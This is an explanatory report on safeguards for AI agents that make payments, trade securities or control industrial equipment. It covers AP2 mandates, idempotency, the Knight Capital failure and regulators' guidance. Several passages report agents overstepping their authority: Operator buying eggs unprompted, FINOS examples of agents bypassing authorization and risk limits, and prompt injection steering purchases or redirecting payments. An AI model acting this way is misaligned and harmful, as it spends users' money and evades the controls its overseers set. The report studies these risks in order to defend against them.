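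The protocol has three roles besides the shopping agent and the merchant. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The merchant's payment processor takes the payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, and no AI model may control it. One company can play several of these roles. An AI agent may handle messages for the merchant or the payment companies, but deterministic code must do all the verification.

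### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a particular pair of trainers. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant sends back a checkout listing the shoes and the price, 199 dollars, and signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and picks one.
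3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the shopper the purchase, confirms the shopper's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider verifies the signature on the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant verifies that the mandate matches the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
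7. The processor verifies that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

The signature in step 4 may come from a key tied to the shopper's own digital credential or from one belonging to the company providing the agent. In the second case, the signature proves only that the company vouches for the shopper's consent, so the merchant and the credential provider have to trust that company.

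According to the specification, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this procedure, since the shopper is there to approve the final price. AP2 is more useful when the shopper has left.

### A purchase under limits signed in advance

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes sample data for such a purchase. The open payment mandate caps the price at 200 dollars, names one permitted merchant and expires after an hour. The matching open checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe.

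The trusted surface shows the shopper these limits and signs the open mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key. The shopper then leaves. When the agent finds the shoes, the merchant signs a checkout as before, but the agent writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.

The credential provider receives both payment mandates. It verifies the signature on the open mandate, verifies that the agent named in it signed the closed one, and compares the amount and payee with the limits. The merchant does the same with the two checkout mandates and compares the items. If either finds a limit it doesn't recognize, it must treat the limit as broken. It can then ask for the shopper to come back and approve the purchase directly.

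| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Who refuses, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The named shoes for 199 dollars, within the hour | Accepted | |
| The same shoes after the price rises to 205 dollars | Refused | Credential provider: above the cap |
| The same shoes for 180 dollars from another shop | Refused | Credential provider: payee not permitted. The other shop should refuse too |
| Different shoes for 150 dollars from the permitted merchant | Refused | Merchant: item not permitted |
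| The named shoes for 199 dollars, two hours later | Refused | Credential provider and merchant: mandates expired |
| A second pair a few minutes after the first | Should fail | The agent's own signing software. The others may refuse but don't have to |

The shopper depends on the merchant to refuse the wrong shoes. The payment companies normally don't receive the list of items, to protect privacy, and the price is within the cap and the shop is the right one. If the merchant skips its check, the payment goes through. The signed records would then help the shopper prove in a dispute that the merchant had broken the rules.

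The merchant restriction also depends on how software identifies a merchant. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, wrote a mandate for a merchant whose identifier was blank. The verifier in AP2's code library accepted a closed payment mandate for a different merchant with the same name and website, because it compares identifiers only when both are filled in. Another component might catch the substitution in a real deployment. But developers could easily repeat the mistake, because AP2's definition of a merchant requires an identifier and one of its examples of a permitted merchant leaves it out.

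Units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the price cap in cents, so the sample cap of 20000 means $200. Another example on the same page gives a cap of 100.50, which by that definition is about one dollar. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow purchases up to a hundred times the intended limit.

### Why an approval should cover one payment, once

If the shopper's approval specified the amount but not the payee, a manipulated agent could send the 199 dollars to a thief. If it specified the payee but not the amount, the merchant could charge 1,990 dollars. If it specified both but remained valid after use, the merchant could charge 199 dollars ten times.

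AP2 handles the first two problems with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. Let $C$ be the checkout that the merchant signed and $H$ the hash function. Both closed mandates must contain the same value:

$$h_{\text{checkout}} = h_{\text{payment}} = H(C)$$

If someone changes the price or moves the payment mandate to another purchase, the new checkout $C'$ has a different hash and verification fails. This protects the shopper only if every party's software compares the hashes. Jiang and colleagues found that a function in AP2's code library lets developers skip this comparison. When the researchers called the function without the expected value for the final checkout, it accepted a payment mandate that belonged to a different checkout.

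AP2's protection against repeated use is weaker. After signing one closed mandate, the agent must not sign another under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. It is strange to give the agent the main duty here, because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. To address this, AP2 says that ordinary code, which the model can't influence, should control the agent's key. If a bug in that code allows a second purchase, the credential provider, the card network and the processor may refuse the overlapping mandate, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

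Some mandates deliberately allow repeat purchases within a total budget $B$. If the agent has already spent $s$, a new payment $a$ must satisfy

$$s + a \le B$$

With a budget of 1,000 dollars and 700 already spent, a payment of 250 passes. If two such payments arrive together and the verifier checks each against the 700 already spent, both pass and the total reaches 1,200. The verifier therefore has to reserve the money in a single step before it approves the payment, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of two purchasing agents.

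Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, propose moving these checks out of the agent. Their design, from eBay, puts a verifier between agents and the payment service. The verifier calculates a hash of the circumstances in which the agent is using the mandate and compares it with the hash in the signed mandate:

$$H_{\text{ctx}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{scope})$$

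The symbol $\|$ means the software joins the values into one text. A mandate for one merchant therefore fails at another. This minimal list has no separate item for the amount, so an operator would need to add one or include the amount in the scope.

Each mandate also carries a nonce, a value meant for one use. The verifier looks the nonce up and records it in one indivisible operation, so only one of two simultaneous requests with the same nonce can succeed. The verifier can delete the nonce once the mandate has expired. If a mandate is valid for a period $\Delta t$ from time $t_0$ and the agent first uses it at a later time $u$, the verifier keeps the nonce until $u + \Delta t$, which is no earlier than the mandate's expiry at $t_0 + \Delta t$.

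In simulations, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. A comparison system that verified only signatures and expiry stopped none. The comparison system lacked exactly the checks that the attacks were meant to test, so this gap is weak evidence of how AP2 would perform in practice. Aviv and colleagues add that this work examined version 0.1, and that version 0.2 introduced some defences against replay. The simulations show that the extra checks take little time and that a system needs both of them, because a nonce doesn't stop the first use of a mandate at the wrong merchant.

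### How a lost reply can lead to a second payment

A failed connection can cause a double payment even without an attacker. Suppose the processor takes 199 dollars, but the connection fails before its reply reaches the agent. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it assumes the payment failed and starts again, the shopper pays twice.

Single-use mandates only partly prevent duplicate payments. If the agent sends the same mandate again, the verifier rejects it as a replay. But the agent may mistake the rejection for a failed purchase, obtain a new mandate and pay again, so the shopper is charged twice even though each mandate was used only once.

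In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models tasks in simulated apps where an action could return an error without indicating whether it had taken effect. One agent retried after such an error and paid 200 dollars twice. This fault alone caused the weaker models to fail 34 percent of the tasks they had previously completed.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it helps, but doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post and got no answer in time. It listed the recent posts to check, then published again. The first request had only been delayed and took effect afterwards, so the post appeared twice. An agent could repeat a bank transfer that is still in progress in the same way.

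The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time the agent repeats a request. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a service that saves this identifier in the same database transaction as the action. The service returns the original receipt if the same request arrives again, and rejects any request that reuses the identifier with different contents. The agent can also use the identifier to check what happened to its request.

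The choice of identifier matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it as

$$k = \mathrm{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action},\ \text{contents},\ \text{time period})$$

The time period separates a retry from a later, identical purchase. But with ten-minute periods, a request at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 get different keys, and both could go through. Two intentional payments of the same amount within one period would share a key, and the service would drop the second. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) concludes that identifiers from the model alone don't reliably exclude duplicates.

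The hash of the closed mandate, which AP2 receipts already use as a reference, is a good candidate. A processor that stored the hash with the payment could return the same receipt whenever the agent sent the same mandate again. The agent's software would have to resend that mandate, without signing a new one, until it got an answer.

Jiang and colleagues showed the benefit in another scheme, the Machine Payments Protocol. They let a payment succeed and then made delivery of the purchased service fail. A simple retry started a second payment, but a retry with the original payment credential requested only the delivery.

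### What a signature cannot prove

A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed particular limits, but not that the shopper understood them. The agent writes the mandate, so if it misunderstands the request, the limits may be wrong. The trusted surface gives the shopper a chance to notice, but Anthropic's test of Claude Code suggests that many people will approve without reading closely. AP2's standard checkout limits cover only merchants and items, so a shopper who needs the shoes by Friday can't include that deadline without an extension to the protocol.

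The signature also doesn't prove that the agent chose well. Suppose the shopper allows any of five shoe brands for up to 200 dollars, and hidden text on a product page persuades the agent to pick the worst pair at 199. The purchase still has valid signatures and stays within the limits. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2, distinguishes protecting the payment from protecting the reasoning behind it. AP2 leaves this problem unsolved and relies on the limits to keep the loss small, so the protection depends on how tight they are. A monthly budget of 1,000 dollars at any shop leaves much more room for a bad choice than a 200-dollar cap on a named shoe.

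The bad advice can also come from an ordinary acquaintance. In Lia and Dipta's tests, people other than the user sent messages asking the agent to change something the user had specified, such as where a payment should go. These messages caused the strongest group of models to fail 55 percent of the tasks they had previously completed. A list of permitted payees would stop a payment redirected to someone not on the list, but it wouldn't stop a change of shoe size if the mandate allowed several sizes.

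Mandates also don't protect users if the agent can pay without them. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen through his grocery account for $31.43, including fees, without asking him to confirm. A merchant that required a checkout mandate would have rejected the order, because Fowler had approved only a search. A grocery site with a saved card accepts any order from a logged-in account. As with the token in the PocketOS case, the agent had more authority than its task needed.

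### Who bears the loss

AP2 leaves the question of who pays for a mistake to payment networks and the law, though its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. If either changes, the authentication becomes invalid.

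A purchase with the user present fits this rule well, but a purchase under advance limits fits less well because the shopper authenticates a cap and the agent signs the final amount. Whether such a payment satisfies the rule may depend on whether the bank treats the customer or the merchant as initiating it, since payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement get different treatment.

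If the customer did not authorize a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if a card was lost or stolen, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The shopper in the example would therefore have a good claim if the agent paid 205 dollars, which the mandate didn't allow. If the agent bought unwanted shoes for 199 dollars, the payment was probably authorized, and the shopper would have to rely on the merchant's return policy or consumer law. The directive also allows refunds of some merchant-initiated payments that exceed what the customer could reasonably have expected, but a shopper who signed a cap of 200 dollars would find it hard to argue that 199 dollars was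 unexpected.

In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive. It would require banks to refund customers tricked into a payment by a fraudster posing as their bank. That requirement wouldn't obviously cover a payment by an agent that a dishonest shop had misled.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorized payments. The limit rises to 500 dollars after that, and a customer who doesn't report unauthorized payments within 60 days of receiving a statement can owe more. Credit cards have a separate rule with a 50 dollar limit.

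The definition of "unauthorized" could be a problem for people who use agents. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who gives a card to someone else is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The interpretation was written for cases involving relatives and co-workers, and it is unsettled whether it extends to software. If it does, the American shopper might be liable even for the 205 dollar purchase. AP2 would improve the shopper's position, because the agent never receives the card and the credential provider had the signed cap. Fowler's case would be harder because he received the eggs, and a payment counts as unauthorized only if the customer gets no benefit from it.

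### Other schemes, and large business payments

The rival schemes verify different things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has approved agents sign their requests to a merchant's website, mainly so that the merchant can tell them from malicious bots. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 and can work with or without it. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as a way to prove what the user approved, with a separate view for each party that needs to verify it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a payment token limited to one merchant, checkout session, currency and maximum amount, with an expiry time. This restricts the agent's spending much as a closed payment mandate does. But Jiang and colleagues found that one of its two interfaces requires an idempotency key for purchases and the other doesn't, so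 retrying a purchase through the second could pay for it twice. The schemes may grow more alike, because members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing the new payment specifications.

Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, and businesses make much larger payments, so they have more reason to require a person's confirmation. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a product from their company, ChainIT, that lets an agent pay routine bills within set limits. A new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method requires biometric approval from a person with independent authority. That person approves a hash of the exact transaction, and the system then issues a single-use credential. With ordinary double approval, two managers can approve one payment on the screen while the file sent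 to the bank contains another, and the hash is meant to prevent this. The paper doesn't measure how many wrong payments the design prevents. The extra approval also takes too long for automated trading orders, though supplier invoices usually allow time for it.

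## Knight Capital and the limits placed on automated trading

A trading program can make more than a thousand trades a second, so nobody can approve them one by one. Brokers set limits in advance, and ordinary code checks each order against them before it reaches the market. US rules have required such checks since 2011. Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked some of the most important of these checks. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

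Knight's software followed fixed instructions that its programmers had written, and no AI model was involved. The case is still relevant to AI agents because the missing checks would have worked the same way whatever kind of program sent the orders.

### An incomplete installation

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

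Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems for sending orders to the market was called SMARS. It split a "parent" order, such as a customer's request for 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders for the venues where shares were available.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the exchange's program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

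Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. The staged installation didn't expose the mistake, presumably because no order carried the flag until the exchange's program opened.

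From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

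SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person approving each trade in five seconds would have needed more than 5,500 hours.

Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which is often a safe response to a bad release. But the earlier version contained the fault, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. Knight had no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

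By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. As a result, some other investors got better prices and others got worse ones. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Within a year, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

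### The rule that already applied

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through the broker's connection (SEC, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010).

Such a broker must have controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. It must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't relax them to get a trade through. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff allow a narrow exception in which a broker can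 hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for itself. At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule requires each broker to decide how high its limits should be and have software enforce them. The six cyber security agencies also let each organization choose its own thresholds, but their advice is voluntary.

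Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unexplained trades collected, but no software stopped the orders when the account went over. The limit failed, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit did. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it depended on someone watching the screen. It raised no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly find out where these came from because the account also held trades from other sources.

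The firm did check orders before they reached SMARS, which was too early to catch an error that SMARS itself introduced. The SEC pointed to a simple missing control, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. If a customer's order is for $Q$ shares, and SMARS has sent child orders for $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$ shares that are either filled or still waiting, the software would require

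$$q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_n \le Q$$

This check would have blocked Power Peg's first surplus order, however small. It needs access to the customer's original order at the last point before orders reach the market, where Knight's systems had failed to share information.

Knight's compliance staff missed the gap because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a different Knight system had used leftover test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. The chief executive's certificate was also defective because it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the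 rule.

### The arithmetic of a limit

A basic pre-trade check adds the value of a new order to the firm's current exposure, which is the value of its positions and of the orders still waiting in the market. If $p_i$ is the firm's position in stock $i$ (negative for a short position), $w$ the value of the waiting orders, $v$ the value of the new order and $L$ the limit, the software accepts the order only if

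$$\sum_i |p_i| + w + v \le L$$

Suppose the limit is $10 million, and the firm has positions worth $7 million and waiting orders worth $2 million. A new order for $0.8 million passes, because the total comes to $9.8 million. Another order for $0.5 million would bring the total to $10.3 million, so the software rejects it. If the check ignored waiting orders, as Knight's position limits did, it would start from $7 million and could accept another $3 million. The firm would then have $12.8 million of exposure once all the orders went through. The formula also treats every order as adding to exposure, so the software needs a separate rule for orders that reduce a position, or a firm at its limit couldn't sell what it holds.

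The vertical bars stop short positions from cancelling out long ones. Knight's final long and short positions differed by only about $350 million, so they would have fallen within a $400 million limit on the difference, even though they totaled $6.65 billion.

Over 45 minutes, that is an average of about $148 million of new exposure a minute, and the $460 million loss averages about $10 million a minute. The table shows roughly when different limits would have stopped the orders and how much Knight would have lost, assuming exposure and losses both grew at a steady rate.

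| Limit on total exposure | Time until the limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| No enforced limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These are rough estimates. The orders probably didn't arrive at an even pace, and some of the loss came later, as Knight got rid of the shares. Smaller positions would also have moved prices less, so the true losses under a limit might have been lower. Even a generous limit would have prevented most of the loss, and it would have taken effect before anyone understood what was wrong.

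### What regulators say about AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, states that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A broker with market access therefore has to check the orders an agent places through it as it would check anyone else's.

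FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user gave or meant to give them, and that many reasoning steps can make a result hard to trace. It says firms "may wish to consider" where to require human oversight, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. For generative AI in general, FINRA suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. Such records would help with the problem Knight's staff had on the morning of the failure if each order also identified the agent that sent it.

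*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution among the uses of agents that firms are beginning to explore. The post creates no new requirements.

British regulators have described what they want in more detail, though they too rely mainly on existing rules. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, said it would develop a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Knight's test-data loss in 2011 shows why, because the firm treated that warning as an isolated fault. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms lacked formal processes to test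 and approve their uses of AI, which left gaps in documentation and made the systems harder to audit.

In November the FCA published expectations specifically for agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities require authorisation. Authorisation here means the FCA's permission to carry on a regulated business, so an authorised firm still has to decide which orders its agent may place.

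For now, few firms give agents this much freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's survey with the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, and that fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The results describe only the firms that took part, but they suggest that firms have little experience of AI agents trading under hard limits, so the case for such limits rests mainly on experience with older kinds of software.

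Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. In trading, people can still approve the agent's strategy, its limits, any increase in those limits, and a restart after the software has stopped it. These decisions are rare enough for someone to consider them properly.

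### How an agent could get around a limit

Even with its fault, SMARS couldn't look for another way to trade when something blocked it, whereas an AI agent may try to find one. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains a catalogue of AI risks. Its *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* describes several ways a bank's agent could exceed its authority, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

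In one example, a customer-service agent that should only look up balances discovers that it can also call the bank's payment system, and makes transfers after misreading a request or following an injected instruction. In another, an investment agent gets around risk limits and makes trades too risky for the customer. Agents might also skip a required approval or combine several permitted calls to get a result the bank meant to prohibit. FINOS adds that an agent's permissions can grow over time if nobody reviews them.

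The market access rule's requirement of direct control partly helps here, provided the agent has no other route to the exchange and can't edit the limit. Firm-wide limits are also necessary, because a company could give twenty agents $10 million each when it can afford to risk only $100 million in total. As with a shared budget for purchases, the software has to reserve each order's value before it checks the next one.

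However, the rule covers only trading on exchanges and similar venues. It wouldn't stop the customer-service agent from making transfers, so a bank would need separate controls in its payment system. A broker's capital limit also doesn't ensure that a trade suits the customer, since an agent could put a pensioner's savings into one risky stock and stay well below the limit.

Trading also suits numerical limits unusually well, because software can multiply each order's price by its quantity and add up the results. It has no comparable way to add a database deletion to a firewall change. A company could limit how many deletions an agent makes in an hour, but the first deletion might be the one that causes serious damage.

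### Bad trades within the limits

Hard limits don't prevent bad trades that fall within them. Suppose an agent with a $10 million limit misreads a company's results and buys $9 million of its shares. If the price then falls by a fifth, the firm loses $1.8 million. A separate limit of $2 million for any one stock would reduce the loss to $400,000.

An agent can also lose a lot of money while its exposure stays small. If it repeatedly buys 10,000 shares at $20.01 and sells them at $19.99, it loses $200 each time and ends with no position. At one such round trip a second, it would lose $720,000 in an hour, although its exposure never exceeds about $200,000. A loss limit shuts the agent off when its losses reach a preset amount. With a limit of $50,000, this agent would stop after 250 round trips, or a little over four minutes. Knight already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some strategies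 in one trading group, but not for SMARS.

Other harmful trades may make money. An agent could mislead other traders about demand by placing large orders that it plans to cancel, then profit from the price change. Firms look for such behaviour through surveillance, which examines patterns across many orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers to both supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative trading and periodic tests of the limits. Surveillance can detect behaviour that a check on one order can't, but usually only after some of the trades have happened. Ruppert reports that firms are also exploring AI agents for this work. An agent that investigates suspicious trades could save staff a lot of time, but it shouldn't be able to switch off the fixed limits.

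### Many agents acting together

Limits at each firm don't prevent many firms from selling at once. If 100 firms each run an agent with a $50 million limit, and the same news leads all of them to sell, they could sell $5 billion of shares without any firm exceeding its limit. People also sell together in a panic, but agents that run on similar models may react more alike and much faster.

Breeden warns that this could amplify price swings in markets already under stress. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank had said in April that it would test for such herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is working with Germany's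 central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which design features make agents more likely to herd. Breeden gave no results from this work in June, so the size of the risk is still uncertain. British MPs had criticized the regulators in January for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly.

One possible remedy is a market-wide shut-off. US exchanges already have circuit breakers, which normally pause all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. They give people time to think, but only after prices have fallen. Breeden asks whether markets also need a comparable control that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To stop only the faulty agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, and that depends on the kind of agent identity the FCA wants to develop.

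Shutting off trading agents could also make a market fall worse. If agents made up a large share of the buyers, stopping them all would leave other investors with far fewer buyers. An exchange could instead block only the orders that increase an agent's exposure and let the agent keep reducing its positions, but in a falling market most of the orders still allowed would be sales.

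## AI control of industrial equipment

AI models now adjust some industrial processes directly. Google let one run the cooling in several of its data centres in 2018, and nine government agencies published advice on this use of AI in December 2025. Industrial plants have limits on temperature, pressure, speed and flow, and the more dangerous plants often have separate equipment that shuts a process down when it crosses a limit.

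### Controllers, safety systems and the Purdue levels

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the control loops that most OT uses. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of water in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called a setpoint, and sends a command to a valve, motor or switch. If the water is too warm, the controller opens a cooling valve a little further and measures again. Depending on the loop, this repeats at intervals of a few milliseconds to a few minutes. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores its own instructions.

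Operators usually change the setpoints and leave the control loops unchanged. The AI systems in this section mostly do the same, so the ordinary controllers keep working underneath them.

Some dangerous processes also have a safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers chose beforehand, the safety system brings the process to a safe state. For example, a controller might hold a boiler at 10 bar of pressure, and the safety system would cut off the fuel if the pressure reached 14 bar. Engineers traditionally kept the two completely separate so that a fault in the controller couldn't disable the safety system. NIST notes that some modern designs let them communicate or combine them in one device.

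The Purdue model sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the office computers. The nine agencies adopted the version in *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023), and the table follows it. The last column gives the agencies' examples of how companies use, or might use, AI at each level.

| Level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
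|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control room for one process | Models that warn operators of early signs of a fault |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Engineering workstations, stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
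| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, email, billing | AI agents and language models for business processes, analysis of plant data |

A buffer zone normally separates level 3 from level 4. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organization, the preferred method is for one side to leave data in the zone and the other to collect it, so that neither has full control. Real networks don't always follow this design. In 2023 Santander Pelaez found 499 industrial control screens that anyone on the internet could open.

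### Why mistakes in a plant are harder to correct

An agent that deletes a database can ruin a company, but a wrong command in a chemical plant can kill someone, so different checks are acceptable there. NIST advises strict control of access to operational technology (OT) but warns that it shouldn't get in the way of people responding to an emergency. If a credential has expired, a cloud provider can safely refuse a deletion, but a plant that refuses an operator's command to open a relief valve may make an accident worse.

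Timing is also stricter, because a controller that reacts two seconds late may be too late to prevent damage. OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and old equipment may lack the memory for encryption, error logs or passwords. The six cyber security agencies recommend requiring fresh proof of identity before each privileged call, but an old controller may be unable to check it, in which case the company would have to put the check in a newer device in front of the controller.

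The effects of a wrong command to industrial equipment often can't be undone. Restoring the old setpoint doesn't repair a cracked pipe or recover a spoiled batch. The SANS Institute found that organizations contained 55 percent of industrial security incidents within 48 hours, but nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to fix. Staff have to check the state of each device and coordinate with safety engineers before they restart a line. A plant damaged by an AI system would need similar checks, although the SANS figures cover security incidents rather than AI mistakes.

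### What the nine agencies recommend

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The six agencies that later wrote the May 2026 advice on agents produced it with the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber security agencies. The guidance is voluntary.

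The agencies observe that companies typically use predictive models, such as those that estimate a bearing's remaining life, at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't prohibit anything. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies don't say whether language models may make less critical decisions, such as slowing a pump within fixed limits.

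For AI that only gives advice, the agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the model without giving it standing access to plant systems. One of their examples is a system that predicts industrial generator failures 30 days ahead. An attacker who took over that system could produce false predictions, which might lead the company to replace a good part or neglect a bad one, but could not reach the generator through it. This protection is lost when the AI controls equipment, because its commands have to enter the plant's systems.

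The agencies therefore want companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, though they don't forbid it. Where a model updates control logic, they suggest adding points at which a person can step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the process.

They also recommend three measures that apply whether or not a person approves each change:

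- The company sets safe operating bounds for its devices, so that staff can detect when the model drifts or behaves abnormally.
- The logs record the AI under its own identity, distinct from any person or ordinary machine, much as Amazon's do for its agents.
- The process can fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and the company decides in advance how poor the AI's results must be before that happens.

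The guidance gives no figures for any of this and doesn't list which operations count as critical, so engineers at each plant have to set the bounds. This is sensible because plants differ so much, but it makes compliance hard to judge from outside.

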